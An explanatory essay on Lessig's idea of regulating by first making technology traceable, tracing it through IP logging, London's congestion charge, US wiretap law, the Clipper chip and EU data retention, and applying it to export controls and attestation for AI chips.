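# Regulating by Requiring Traceable Technology, and Its Use for AI Computing Power

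## Why identification makes behaviour easier to regulate

Regulation by traceability helps a government enforce rules when it cannot easily tell who did what. The government first gets the technology changed so that investigators can link an action or a device to a responsible person or organisation, and then enforces its rule. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called this pattern the "regulatory two-step" when describing it for the internet. His fullest account is in the revised edition of his book, *Code Version 2.0* (2006). Policymakers and researchers now apply the same logic to artificial intelligence, above all to the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models.

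Lessig defines *regulability* as "the capacity of a government to regulate behavior within its ...". It comes in degrees and depends heavily on how much the regulator knows about who someone is, where they are and what they are doing. Lessig's example is a rule that no child in Pennsylvania may see pornography online. To enforce it, the state has to establish whether a user is a child, whether the user is in Pennsylvania, and whether the material is pornography. If it cannot establish any one of these, it must either leave the rule unenforced or apply it far too widely, for example to adults in Maine.

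### Four constraints on behaviour

Law is one of four constraints on behaviour that Lessig identifies, and he illustrates them with someone who wants to smoke. When he wrote, American law barred shops from selling cigarettes to anyone under eighteen and required them to check the identification of anyone under twenty-six. Social norms affect smokers more often in daily life. A smoker is expected to ask the other passengers before lighting up in a private car, but not the other guests at a picnic, and the police do not enforce this. The market constrains smokers through the price of cigarettes. Lessig calls the fourth constraint architecture, which for a cigarette means how it is made. Nicotine makes smoking hard to quit, and a strong smell keeps cigarettes out of many rooms where a smokeless one would be accepted. On the internet, architecture means the hardware, software and protocols that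 determine what users can do and what others can know about them.

These constraints differ in how much they depend on identification. The price of a packet and the smell of the smoke affect every smoker, whether or not anyone can identify them. A legal penalty affects only people the authorities can find, and a norm affects mostly people whom others can see. Legislatures can also work through the other constraints, by taxing tobacco, for example, and a government that cannot find offenders has good reason to consider architecture.

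### Identity, authentication and credentials

Finding an offender or stopping a minor from buying cigarettes requires checking a fact about a person. Lessig uses *identity* to mean all the true facts about a person, company or thing, including names, addresses, driving licence numbers and past purchases. *Authentication* is his term for checking a claim about one of these facts, and a *credential* is a standard device for doing so, such as a passport.

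He illustrates them with a bank teller. A woman comes to the counter, says that she owns a certain account and asks to withdraw all the money in it. The teller has to authenticate this claim about her identity, and wants to be surer than usual because the record shows a large balance. The woman gives a name and produces two credentials, all of which match, and her signature on the withdrawal slip looks right. Finally, the teller checks with the manager, who opened the account and recognises her. Each step adds some confidence without amounting to proof, and the teller stops when there is enough for the sum at stake. Most of the woman's identity never comes up, because the bank only needs to settle whether the account is hers.

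Credentials vary in how hard they are to abuse and how much they disclose. Early credit cards authenticated whoever held them, which made them worth stealing. A cash card that also needs a password is less useful to a thief, unless its owner has written the password on it. Lessig points out in *On liberty in cyberspace* that a driving licence shows the police a name, sex, age and address because there is no other simple way to tie the card to the person holding it. An online certificate could confirm only that a user is an adult, which is all a rule about age needs, but it could also disclose all the user's details at once if its designers did not separate them.

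Offline, much authentication happens without anyone asking for it. A witness can tell the police that the robber was a tall white man. A pornography shop will probably recognise a child as a child, even one on stilts and wearing a false moustache. Lessig argues that ordinary law enforcement depends on such facts more than people notice, and that crime would rise if criminals were invisible or witnesses had no memory.

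Licence plates work differently, and they are closer to what governments later wanted from computers. Bystanders learn almost nothing about a car's owner from its plate number, but a public register links that number to a name, so the police can look up the owner after a hit-and-run. *Traceability* is this ability to link an action or a device to someone responsible afterwards. It requires a mark on the thing, a record that connects the mark to a person, and an authority with access to the record. A built-in weakness is that the register identifies the car's owner, who may not have been driving.

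### What the internet's basic protocols leave out

The internet started without any equivalent of a face or a licence plate. It runs on a family of protocols called TCP/IP. Software splits a file into packets and labels each one with the internet protocol (IP) addresses of its sender and destination. Machines called routers read the destination address and pass the packet along, often through many of them, until it arrives. Delivery requires no other information.

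Lessig gives the example of an email that Al Gore writes in Germany about climate negotiations. TCP/IP does not establish who sent the message, where he was or what it contains. The message may bear Gore's name, but the protocol provides no way to check it. Gore may have sent it through a server in Washington, so the sender's address need not point to Germany. The addressing on the packets doesn't show that they carry an email, let alone one about the climate.

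This was a deliberate choice. It followed a principle that the network architects Jerome Saltzer, David Clark and David Reed named "end-to-end", which is to keep the core of the network simple and leave functions such as identification or encryption to the applications at its edges. Lessig credits the principle with much of the internet's growth. A side effect was that people were anonymous online by default, whereas staying anonymous on a street takes effort.

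The same protocols could support different designs, as two American universities showed in the mid-1990s when they connected their users to the internet. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a wall socket and get full, anonymous access. The provost, a free-speech scholar, had approved anonymous communication when the technicians asked him about it. At Harvard Law School, the socket did not work until the user registered the machine, which only members of the university could do. From then on, the network tied all traffic from the machine to its registration. Harvard could therefore trace misconduct to its source, which Chicago mostly could not do.

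In *Climbing the Walls of Your Electronic Cage*, a review of the first edition of Lessig's book, the law professor Steven Hetcher (2000) argued that Lessig went too far in claiming that the internet of 1995 was unregulable. Hetcher observed that regulability does not by definition require identification technology, and that a government can also act by ordinary statute. His example was the American copyright law that shelters internet providers from liability for many of their activities, which applies to companies and needs no new way of recognising users. He still granted that the early internet was difficult to regulate, and the 2006 edition of Lessig's book similarly describes regulating it as difficult, though not impossible. The narrower claim that remains is that identification makes enforcement cheaper and more precise. Without identification, a government can still put duties on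 intermediaries such as internet providers.

### From an IP address to a subscriber

Internet providers are such companies, and their records make most online activity more traceable than it feels. Lessig describes an employee who attacks his boss on a web forum under an invented name. The only true information the forum's operator has about him is the IP address the post came from and the time it arrived. A public look-up shows which internet provider the address belongs to. The provider then checks its logs to find the paying customer whose account was using the address at that time. As with a licence plate, there is a mark, which is the address, and a register, which is the provider's log.

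The chain breaks easily. If the provider has deleted the log, or never kept one, the address can't be linked to a subscriber. If the employee posted from an internet café, the address identifies only the café. Even an unbroken chain identifies only a subscription, which a whole household may share.

The shortage of addresses has created a newer difficulty. Many networks have more computers than public addresses, so their equipment lets many machines share one address and tells the connections apart by a second number, the port. A server elsewhere on the internet can record the shared address and port but not the individual machine's private address, according to M3AAWG's *NAT Best Practices*, guidance from an industry group that fights online abuse. *Internet-Facing Server Logging* (Durand, 2011), a recommendation for people who run servers, says that a provider therefore needs the port number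 and an accurate time to single out one customer. A later technical draft, *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, says that servers do not routinely log port numbers and that this makes suspects harder to identify.

### Traceability as a by-product and as a duty

This system of tracing is a by-product of businesses solving their own practical problems, and no government designed it. A web server needs an address so that it can send back the page, and a provider identifies its customers so that it can charge them. Netscape, an early browser company, introduced cookies in 1994. These small files allowed an online shop to keep track of a customer's basket from one page to the next, and they also let a site track a machine.

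Records that companies keep as a by-product of their business are convenient for a government, because it doesn't have to pay for them or pass a law. But they last only as long as the business reason does, and the company decides what to record and when to delete it. German internet providers, for example, keep records of which subscriber had which IP address for a few days, if at all, according to the German Federal Government's *Draft Law on the Introduction of IP Address Storage* (2026), so police can identify a subscriber this way only if they ask in time. The draft would require providers to store these records for three months, including port numbers and the period of use to the second, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Providers would not store the addresses that a subscriber visited, the content of messages or the subscriber's location.

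The cabinet approved the bill on 22 April 2026. The same day, the internet industry association eco objected in *After Cabinet Decision* (2026) that the bill fell short of what the European Court of Justice requires. The bill was still before parliament in mid-November. The Piratenpartei, which opposes it, cites figures from the Federal Criminal Police Office in *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026). The office examined about 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse. Investigators could have matched about 85% of them to a connection with 14 days of storage, and about 90% with 26 days. For this offence, extending storage from 26 days to three months could therefore add at most about ten percentage points. The police office and the government both caution that the figures do not carry over directly to other crimes, some of which may take longer to come to light.

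The dispute shows that when traceability becomes compulsory, police no longer depend on whatever records a provider keeps for billing, and the records become far more uniform. But the state then has to justify what companies record, for how long and about whom. In this case the records cover every internet subscriber in the country, nearly all of them under no suspicion.

### AI chips, export licences and digital signatures

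In AI, the things to trace are mostly hardware and the customers who use it. An *AI chip* is a data-centre processor built for AI work, such as one of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), that performs many simple calculations in parallel. A *data centre* is a building that supplies thousands of these chips with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. A *cloud provider*, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, owns or leases data centres and rents out their computing power, usually called *compute*. Customers send work over the internet and may be in another country. A chip's owner and its user are therefore often different parties, as a car's owner and driver can be.

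The chips produce a *trained model*. During training, software adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model does well at tasks such as predicting text. The result is a set of files. Anyone who has those files and suitable hardware can run the model, generally on far fewer chips than its training took. Some developers keep the files on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the files, making the model *open-weight*, so people can download and run it without the developer's involvement.

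Governments already use export controls to regulate where AI chips go. An *export licence* is a government's permission to send particular goods or technology to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes the rules on which AI chips need a licence for which countries and users, handles applications together with other departments, and investigates violations. An applicant has to answer the regulator's three questions: who will receive the goods, where, and for what purpose. The answers describe a plan at the time of sale. If someone later moves a legally sold chip to an unauthorised place or user, which is called *diversion*, the regulator cannot detect it from the paperwork alone.

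Cryptography offers one way to get evidence from the hardware itself. Lessig stresses that encryption can identify as well as keep secrets. This use builds on a technique that the computer scientists Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman announced in the mid-1970s, which uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps one key private and publishes the other, and it is impractical to work out the private key from the public one. To make a *digital signature*, the owner combines a message with the private key to produce a short string of data. Anyone can then test the message and the string against the public key, and the test fails if even one character of the message has changed.

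A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed that exact message. It does not show that the message is true or, by itself, whose key it is. A trusted party has to vouch for the key's owner, as a passport office vouches that a name and a photograph belong to the same person. A chip maker could place a private key inside each chip and publish a signed list of the matching public keys. The chip could then produce a signed statement about its identity or state, called an *attestation*, and an outsider could check that it came from a chip on the list. But if a thief extracts the key, the thief's signatures will pass the same check.

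## The two-step: change the design, then enforce the rule

Police can trace a car by its licence plate because the law makes drivers display one. Chapter 5 of *Code: Version 2.0* explains how a government could bring something similar to the internet, where it can't easily reach the people it wants to regulate but can reach the technology they use. Lessig's argument has four steps:

1. A behaviour is hard to regulate directly, because the authorities cannot tell who is responsible for it.
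2. The technology that people use for it comes from a fairly small number of companies, which are commercial and easy to find.
3. The government gets those companies to add some form of identification.
4. The authorities can now enforce the original rule, even if nobody has changed a word of it.

Much depends on whether the state can enforce the rule. Telephone companies are Lessig's model of an intermediary that a state can regulate, because there are few of them and officials can easily check whether they comply. When Congress required them in 1994 to keep their networks open to wiretaps, their customers had no practical way to refuse the new design. Lessig expected internet telephone companies such as Skype and Vonage to comply with such rules too, because defying the United States government would make it hard to build a valuable business. The volunteers who built much of the early internet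 would have been harder to regulate, because they had ideological reasons to refuse and little money at stake.

Lessig used Google's Chinese search engine as his example of how far a company will go to stay in a market. By his 2006 account, Google had agreed to leave out sites the Chinese government wanted to block, without telling users that anything was missing. He wrote that he might have done the same if he had been running the company.

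### London's congestion charge

Lessig's first example of the two-step is traffic control in central London. The area had too many cars, and the city had no simple way to keep out the unnecessary ones. It required license plates that a video camera could read, and installed enough cameras to monitor which cars were where. From February 2003 it charged most drivers £5 a day to use the district between 7 a.m. and 6.30 p.m., and in July 2005 it raised the charge to £8. By Lessig's figures, after 18 months traffic was down 15%, traffic delays 32%, and delays on the main routes into the zone 20%.

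Traffic stayed down after charging began. Transport for London's *Congestion Charging four years on* reported that about 70,000 fewer vehicles a day entered the zone in 2006 than before charging, a drop of 21% from about 334,000. But by August 2008 congestion had returned to its old level, and *Congestion Charging five years on* (2008) attributed this to a loss of road space. Although the cameras still identified cars and the charge still kept drivers away, faster journeys also depended on how much road there was, so a government can complete both steps and still miss its goal.

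London was also an easier case than the internet because the city could put cameras on its own streets and did not have to persuade a company to redesign anything. Although only some drivers owed money, the city had to use the cameras to monitor all of them.

### Why a higher chance of detection deters

Traceability deters people by raising the penalty they can expect, which is the actual penalty multiplied by the probability of detection. An offence pays when

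gain > probability of detection × penalty.

Suppose an offence brings a gain of 10 and carries a penalty of 100. Deterrence begins when the authorities detect more than 10% of offences, because the expected penalty then exceeds the gain. If they detect only 2%, the expected penalty is 2 and the offender comes out 8 ahead on average. If better tracing raises detection to 15%, the expected penalty rises to 15 and the offender loses 5 on average, even though the statutory penalty has not changed. At 2% detection, the legislature would have to raise the penalty above 500 to make the offence unprofitable.

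Legislatures sometimes raise penalties instead. Lessig cites the American judge Richard Posner, who argued that Congress radically increased criminal punishments after the Supreme Court under Earl Warren made it harder to convict people. Authorities can also make an example of a few offenders. In a case Hetcher describes, a Shanghai court sentenced a Chinese software vendor to two years in jail for selling 30,000 email addresses to a dissident journal based in the United States. According to a press report Hetcher quotes, such cases are a way to scare users into policing themselves. Tracing is attractive compared with these methods because a state that catches more offenders can punish each of them less.

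The calculation assumes that offenders have a rough idea of their chances and act on it. It also depends on what they stand to gain. Someone who expects a gain of 20 will still go ahead at 15% detection. Lessig claims only that better detection would change the decision for a "significant range" of offenders, and he expects it to drive their bad behaviour elsewhere. If they move to another service without tracing, the state still has to deal with their offences, even though the first service no longer does.

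Even with perfect tracing, people can choose to break the rule and take the consequences. Lessig distinguishes tracing from architecture that prevents the act, such as a locked door, which also stops people with a good reason to enter.

### How a voluntary credential becomes hard to refuse

The most direct way to make the internet traceable would be to block anyone who does not show a government-issued ID. Lessig considered this politically impossible in the United States, where people distrust even an ordinary national identity card. But he thought governments could achieve most of the same traceability with milder measures, aimed mainly at intermediaries.

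A mandate can be narrow, such as a requirement that gambling sites check the age and residence of their users. The state could also pay people to identify themselves, through a tax break for anyone who files a return with a digital credential. Lessig also suggests a 10% tax on internet purchases that exempts buyers whose certificate shows their home state, which could then collect its own tax. Governments are also large customers for software, so suppliers have a reason to build what governments want to buy. In 1998 the network equipment maker Cisco announced a router that would encrypt traffic but had a switch for turning the encryption off at the government's command.

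Liability is a less visible tool. If the law made credit card companies bear the full cost of online fraud whenever they processed a payment without a proper ID, they would start asking customers for ID. The government can also attach conditions to its own services, for instance by charging for its publications unless readers identify themselves.

London now does something similar with its congestion charge. The daily rate has been £18 since January 2026, and electric cars get 25% off if they are registered for Auto Pay, an account that pays the charge automatically, according to Transport for London's *Changes confirmed to the Congestion Charge to keep London moving sustainably* (2025). The account is optional, but electric car owners without one pay £4.50 more for each day in the zone.

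Lessig expected such measures to reach a tipping point. Suppose that one online shopper in ten carries a digital ID. A shop that insists on one turns away nine customers out of ten, so hardly any shop will. If nine in ten carry one, the shop loses at most a tenth of its customers, and it may save more in fraud than it loses in sales. Each shop that starts asking gives the remaining shoppers another reason to get an ID, so the next shop to ask loses fewer customers. The state only has to push adoption past the point where this process continues by itself. People could still refuse, but they would find much of the internet closed to them. Driving licences have a similar status in America. The law does not require every adult to have one, but life without one is difficult, even for people who don't drive.

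The process could also weaken legal protections. In 1997 the Supreme Court limited how Congress could restrict speech online. Lessig points out that Congress could still require IDs for activities such as gambling. Once many people carried IDs, it would be easier to justify requiring them for access to speech. He calls this an "effective end-run" around the Court's decision.

### An ID that reveals everything, or almost nothing

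Lessig thought the more important question was what kind of ID would spread. He compares one kind to handing over a wallet whenever somebody asks for identification and letting them take whatever information they want. The other kind discloses a single fact, like the certificate that confirms only that a user is an adult.

The second kind could even reveal nothing until decoded. Lessig imagines attaching a mark to each action that, once decoded, leads back to the person responsible. Decoding would require a judge's approval, and nobody could decode the mark if the person had only engaged in protected speech. He thought the wallet would be a disaster for both privacy and security, while the minimal ID could improve both for everyone except people whom the authorities may legitimately track.

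Neither design allows perfect anonymity. With the minimal ID, a shop or website learns very little, but the state can still find out who did what. Privacy then depends on whether the legal limits on decoding hold. If a later government relaxes them, it could also decode any stored marks that people left under the old rules.

### Control that works without being complete

Lessig agreed that some people would always get around controls, but he thought controls would still be useful, just as locks are useful even though burglars can pick them. He called this the principle of "bovinity": "Tiny controls, consistently enforced, are enough to direct very large animals." Cows do not test a wire fence very hard, and he thought most internet users would not try hard to evade controls either, because evasion takes time, money or skill.

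The law professor Jonathan Zittrain gave an example in Cato Unbound's *What Larry Didn't Get* (2009), an online debate held ten years after the first edition of Lessig's book. Thailand had blocked all of YouTube over videos that mocked its king. To get the block lifted, YouTube helped keep those videos from viewers in Thailand while still showing them elsewhere. Zittrain wrote that people with enough skill and determination could get past such barriers, but the vast majority simply watched something else.

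Whether this is good enough depends on the harm. If 2% of London's drivers avoid the charge with false plates, the streets are almost as clear as if everyone had paid. If a single offender could do terrible harm, 2% is far too many, and the people who most want to do that harm will also try hardest to evade the controls. Bovinity is therefore a much stronger argument for rules about mass behaviour than for rules about rare, determined offenders. In the same debate, Lessig said that internet enthusiasts had played down the dangers from people who don't behave like cows, such as spammers and malware writers.

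### Software that users can change

Lessig made a larger concession about open code, which is software whose *source code*, the version programmers can read and edit, is available to everyone. Most commercial software is closed, so customers get only the version that machines run. If a government orders the maker of a closed program to add a tracking function, customers may not notice it and generally can't remove it. With open code, any competent programmer can find the function, remove it and publish the result.

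He had already set out this argument in *The Limits in Open Code* (1999), with an example from Netscape's browser. The French government wanted Netscape to change SSL, the protocol that encrypted transactions between a browser and a website, so that it could decrypt them. But Netscape had opened its browser's code. Even if it had built the version France wanted, other programmers could have replaced the altered SSL code, and few users would have chosen a browser that let a government spy on them.

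The same essay explains which standards are vulnerable to open code. Driving on the right is a *coordinating* standard, and people have little reason to break it because it makes driving possible. A speed limit is a *regulating* standard, which stops people from doing something they may want to do. Open code is no obstacle to coordinating standards, which include most of the internet's early standards. A requirement to be traceable is a regulating standard, so some users will want software without it.

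This weakens the second step of Lessig's argument, because there may be no company whose compliance would be enough to make the rule effective. He noted that volunteers would keep file-sharing going even if the recording industry drove every company that supported it out of business. Open-weight AI models raise a similar problem.

Lessig described this as a relative limit, though. Most users can't rewrite a browser, so they depend on a community of developers, who decide which changes to make. He expected them to remove a government's spying function but leave virus protection alone. Severe enough penalties would also make some of them comply. Users can't change code that a manufacturer has burned into hardware, even if they can read it. A computer may also run only programs that an approved authority has signed, which was the idea behind "trusted computing". Lessig feared that such authorities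 would be reluctant to certify open projects.

### What would make governments act

While Lessig was revising the book, a friend wrote to him that the regulable internet he had predicted in 1999 had not arrived, citing an inbox full of spam. Lessig replied that he had never given a date, but he accepted that he had explained how a government could make the internet traceable without explaining what would push it to do so.

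He found the motive in Zittrain's article *The Generative Internet* (2006). Zittrain argued that the internet had produced so many inventions because anyone could write a program and spread it to millions of general-purpose computers. People who wrote malicious programs had the same freedom. In 2003 a worm called Slammer infected 90% of the machines running a particular Microsoft server in 15 minutes, and a year later the Sasser worm compromised more than 500,000 computers in three days. It would have been no harder to write a worm that wiped the hard drives of a million computers at once, and nobody had a good explanation for why that had not happened.

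Lessig thought such a disaster would give governments the political will they lacked. His precedent was the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded police powers 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By his account, officials had written most of it long before and had been waiting for an occasion. In Cato Unbound he added that he had once asked a senior government official whether there was a similar law ready for the internet, and that the official had replied, "Of course there is."

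A crisis could plausibly motivate this kind of regulation, but it is a poor basis for a forecast, because a forecast without a date cannot be proved wrong. A crisis is also not always necessary, since London installed its cameras to deal with ordinary traffic.

By 2009 Zittrain was describing a more gradual route. People who were tired of malware were moving to devices and services, such as the iPhone and Facebook, where the company in control decided which software could run. Once enough people had moved, governments could require those companies to add surveillance. Adam Thierer, a libertarian critic of Lessig, answered that nobody had to buy an iPhone and that plenty of open alternatives existed. That is true of any one buyer, but the two-step requires only that most people end up with a few companies, and Zittrain's route would make those companies easier for a state to regulate.

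### How the predictions looked after ten years

Thierer and the journalist Declan McCullagh attacked Lessig's record in the debate. McCullagh noted that Lessig had expected businesses to push for digital certificates, and that Passport, Microsoft's attempt at a general online login, had failed and was not missed. Thierer wrote that anonymity was still the norm online and that technical controls on copying music had failed.

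Lessig admitted that he had been wrong about certificates, but maintained that the internet had still become much more regulable since 1995. Companies could now inspect traffic cheaply, track users through cookies and estimate where they were, all without requiring them to carry an ID. The entrepreneur Cyril Houri had the idea for his location technology when he checked his American email in a Paris hotel and saw an advertisement for an American florist. A website that knew where its visitors were could show them more relevant advertisements. A French court relied on such technology when it required Yahoo to filter its auctions by the user's location.

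On this evidence, Lessig's specific forecast failed, but his more general one was fairly accurate. Tracing improved, but mostly through records and inferences that companies made for their own purposes. He also credited campaigners with preventing some of the outcomes he had feared. They may well have, but that defence makes his more pessimistic predictions almost impossible to test.

McCullagh also doubted that legislators would use this power well. He pointed to the CAN-SPAM Act, which he thought had legalised junk email, and to the Real ID Act, which Congress passed as part of an emergency spending bill for Iraq. He argued that special interests could capture the regulation of software as they had captured other regulation. Lessig shared much of this low opinion of Congress, and had begun to work on political corruption for that reason. But he thought the problem remained even if no one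 competent was available to deal with it, and compared it to an exploding appendix when there is no surgeon on hand.

Thierer wanted to leave software alone and strictly limit the information governments can demand from companies. Lessig supported such limits but did not think they were enough, because the risk also depends on how companies design their systems. For instance, he suggested privacy rules that would steer search engines towards designs that leave nothing for a government to seize.

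## What happened when governments changed phone networks, encryption and websites

Telephone companies were Lessig's model of an intermediary that a state can regulate, and American ones have been under a design mandate for more than thirty years. Police could already tap a phone with a court order, but digital switches and features such as call forwarding were making it harder for phone companies to carry out the order. In October 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which made the companies responsible for fixing this problem but gave the police no new power to listen to calls.

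### Phone networks built for wiretaps

The US statute requires carriers to be able to isolate one customer's communications quickly and let the government intercept them "to the exclusion of any other communications". They must also be able to identify where a targeted call comes from and where it goes.

Congress made this fairly easy for carriers to accept. They had four years to comply and could apply for extensions. The Attorney General had to consult the industry's standards bodies. Under the law's safe-harbour clause, published on govinfo, a carrier complied if it met an accepted industry standard, so the companies wrote much of the technical detail themselves. Congress also authorised $500 million to pay for changes to older equipment.

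Deciding which companies counted as carriers was harder. The act left out "information services", and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) lists that term as one of two definitions that caused much of the dispute. However, the act's definitions, published on govinfo, let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) add any service that replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service, if doing so is in the public interest.

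Several law enforcement agencies petitioned the FCC in 2004 to apply the act to the internet. In August 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband providers with their own networks and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, challenged the decision with others, but an appeals court upheld it 2–1 in June 2006, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Affirms FCC CALEA Broadband Order* (2006). Providers had to comply by 14 May 2007. Converge Digest reported that the FCC refused to let them recover their costs through a national surcharge because it thought a surcharge would give them little reason to keep those costs down.

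Only some internet calls became subject to the wiretap rules, almost thirteen years after Congress passed the act. Lessig had expected both Vonage and Skype to comply with such rules. The order covered Vonage's service because it connected to the phone network, but it did not cover Skype's free calls between computers, which bypassed that network.

### When intruders use the wiretap system

Intruders can take over the systems that phone networks use to copy calls for the police. In 2004 and early 2005, unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including those of the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and the mayor of Athens. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical records. The equipment maker Ericsson had included a wiretapping system in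 a software upgrade that Vodafone installed in early 2003, so the intruders only had to take control of it.

Vodafone had the software that taps phones but had not bought the optional management software in which staff normally enter each court order. With both, an auditor can compare the court orders with the active taps, and a tap without an order is a strong sign of abuse. The Greek decree on how lawful interception should work took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone had ordered the removal of the rogue software. The network had therefore had the tapping capability for two years before the procedures meant to govern it were in place.

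Vodafone found the intrusion by accident while investigating undelivered text messages. Investigators never established who was behind it. Vodafone had alerted the intruders by removing the software immediately, and it later destroyed a visitors' book under its routine retention policy and lost access logs during an upgrade. The Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. The cryptographer Matt Blaze considered the case a definitive illustration of an old warning that interception interfaces become "inviting targets for abuse".

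The American case was much larger. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government, a group known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government and politics, and copied some of the information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. ASIS International names AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile among the companies affected, and says the hackers gained access to the systems carriers use to fulfill surveillance orders. China denied involvement.

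Officials told reporters that the intruders had been inside for "months or longer". SecureWorld (2024) said the intruders may have learned whom American counter-intelligence was watching, which would be more useful to a foreign spy agency than most phone calls. In December 2024, officials said the hackers probably still had access, according to The Record. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners published an advisory on a worldwide campaign by Chinese state hackers that overlapped with Salt Typhoon, based on investigations up to July.

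CALEA may not be to blame for all of this. Phone companies keep call records for billing, so hackers could have stolen those without any wiretap law, and officials did not say in their announcement that the hackers got in through the interception systems. The Greek case is better evidence of the risk from interception systems, because the intruders there did the damage through the interception function itself. Still, both cases show that a system for tracing suspects creates a list of suspects that must also be kept secret.

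Neither affair led to repeal. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA already obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew that ruling in November under a new chairman. Officials had also advised Americans to use encrypted apps, NBC News reported. Carriers cannot decrypt messages sent on these apps, so neither hackers nor police can read them through the carriers' networks.

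### The Clipper chip and the customers who did not want it

The American government had tried to prevent that last problem in 1993. It feared that cheap encryption would make wiretaps useless, and it proposed a chip that would encrypt calls strongly while letting the authorities decrypt them. The approach is called *key escrow*, because someone holds a copy of the key on the government's behalf. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how the Clipper chip did this:

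1. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. Two government agencies each held one share of that key, and neither share was any use alone.
2. At the start of a call the chip sent a short extra field. It contained the serial number and the temporary key for that call, which the chip had encrypted with its permanent key.
3. Police with a wiretap order recorded the call, read the serial number and asked both agencies for their shares.
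4. They combined the shares, recovered the key for the call and listened to it.

The serial number worked rather like a licence plate, with the two agencies as the register.

No law required anyone to use Clipper, but the government relied on two incentives. American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export products containing it. They knew they would not get one for a product the government could not break, while products with Clipper would be freely exportable. The government was also a large customer. In 1992, AT&T had announced a device that encrypted ordinary phone calls. Officials persuaded the company to replace the device's encryption with Clipper and agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new version, which cost over $1,000 per unit. AT&T recalled the original version.

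AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the Clipper chip. The government became the only major customer, and most of the devices it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to Blaze's note *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. The FBI bought 9,000 of them to start the market, according to a passage on the book site Skoob about *Privacy on the Line*, the history by Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau. According to the same passage, the official consultation produced 300 letters against the standard and two in favour, but the government adopted it anyway.

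The critics had several good arguments. Criminals had no reason to choose encryption that the police had announced they could read. The stored keys would need protecting. Clipper required dedicated hardware just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software, and the National Security Agency had designed Clipper's cipher in secret. In 1994 Blaze, of AT&T's research laboratory, also found a weakness in the check meant to force each device to send a usable copy of the key. A modified device could have passed the check and kept the strong encryption without letting the police decrypt anything.

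That discovery was embarrassing but probably did not end the programme. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was the technology industry's case that key escrow would hold back its growth abroad. That plausibly explains why the government gave up the policy, but it explains less about why the product failed, since hardly anyone bought it inside the United States either, where export rules did not apply. Customers had to pay extra for a feature that could only help somebody else, and free encryption software was already available on the internet. The government kept using export licences to promote key escrow for some years, then relaxed most of the export restrictions in 2000.

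The Clipper chip is the clearest failure of the incentives Lessig described. Government purchases and export privileges can make a design common enough to spread on its own only if ordinary customers benefit from it or at least don't object to it.

### Europe's call and internet records

In 2006 the European Union passed the Data Retention Directive, which required phone and internet companies throughout the EU to keep records of who communicated with whom, when, for how long and by what means, along with the location of mobile phones. Customers could not avoid this by choosing another product. Companies had to hold the records for between six months and two years, as Agence Europe notes, but were not to keep the content of communications. The records let police trace a person's contacts and movements from before that person became a suspect, which a wiretap cannot do.

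On 8 April 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) annulled the Data Retention Directive, with effect from the day it had come into force. Taken together, the records kept under it can reveal someone's daily habits, movements and social relationships, according to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014). The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, as ASIL, a society of international lawyers, points out. But the directive affected practically everyone in Europe (Panopticon, *Interfering with the fundamental rights of practically the entire European population*, 2014), did not require any connection between the people recorded and a crime, and set few limits on official access to the records.

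In later cases the Court worked out how much data a state may require companies to keep about everyone. The limit depends on how revealing the data are, as Berthélémy and Lund (2026) summarise in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*.

| Data kept about everyone | What can justify it |
| --- | --- |
| All traffic and location data | A genuine, present or foreseeable threat to national security |
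| The IP address a connection came from | Serious crime, for a limited period; any crime, if companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data |
| Names and other civil identity data | Any crime |

Germany's bill on IP addresses falls in the middle row.

Governments that wanted wider data retention often found a way to continue it. Berthélémy and Lund, who work for groups that campaign against data retention, write that France and Denmark have made the national security exception permanent in practice. Belgium passed a law on "targeted" retention in particular areas, but its criteria cover almost the whole country. According to *Towards new EU data retention rules*, a briefing for the European Parliament by González Vidal and Mildebrath (2026), Austria, Romania, Slovenia and the Netherlands have no general duty to retain data for criminal investigations. Police there depend on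 business records and on orders to preserve particular data.

The rules may loosen again. On 3 September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General whose opinions advise the Court but do not bind it, proposed applying the reasoning about IP addresses to all traffic and location data. Under his proposal, described in the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), companies would have to keep the categories of data in technically separate stores for the whole retention period, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's life. He still thought that several of the Belgian rules before the Court broke EU law, partly because they did not require this separation. The European Data Protection Board had already said that the reasoning about IP addresses cannot justify keeping more revealing data.

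If they follow him, whether mass retention is lawful will depend on system design. Lessig wanted designs that leave nothing to seize, but here all the data would still exist, and a later government could order companies to reconnect the data stores.

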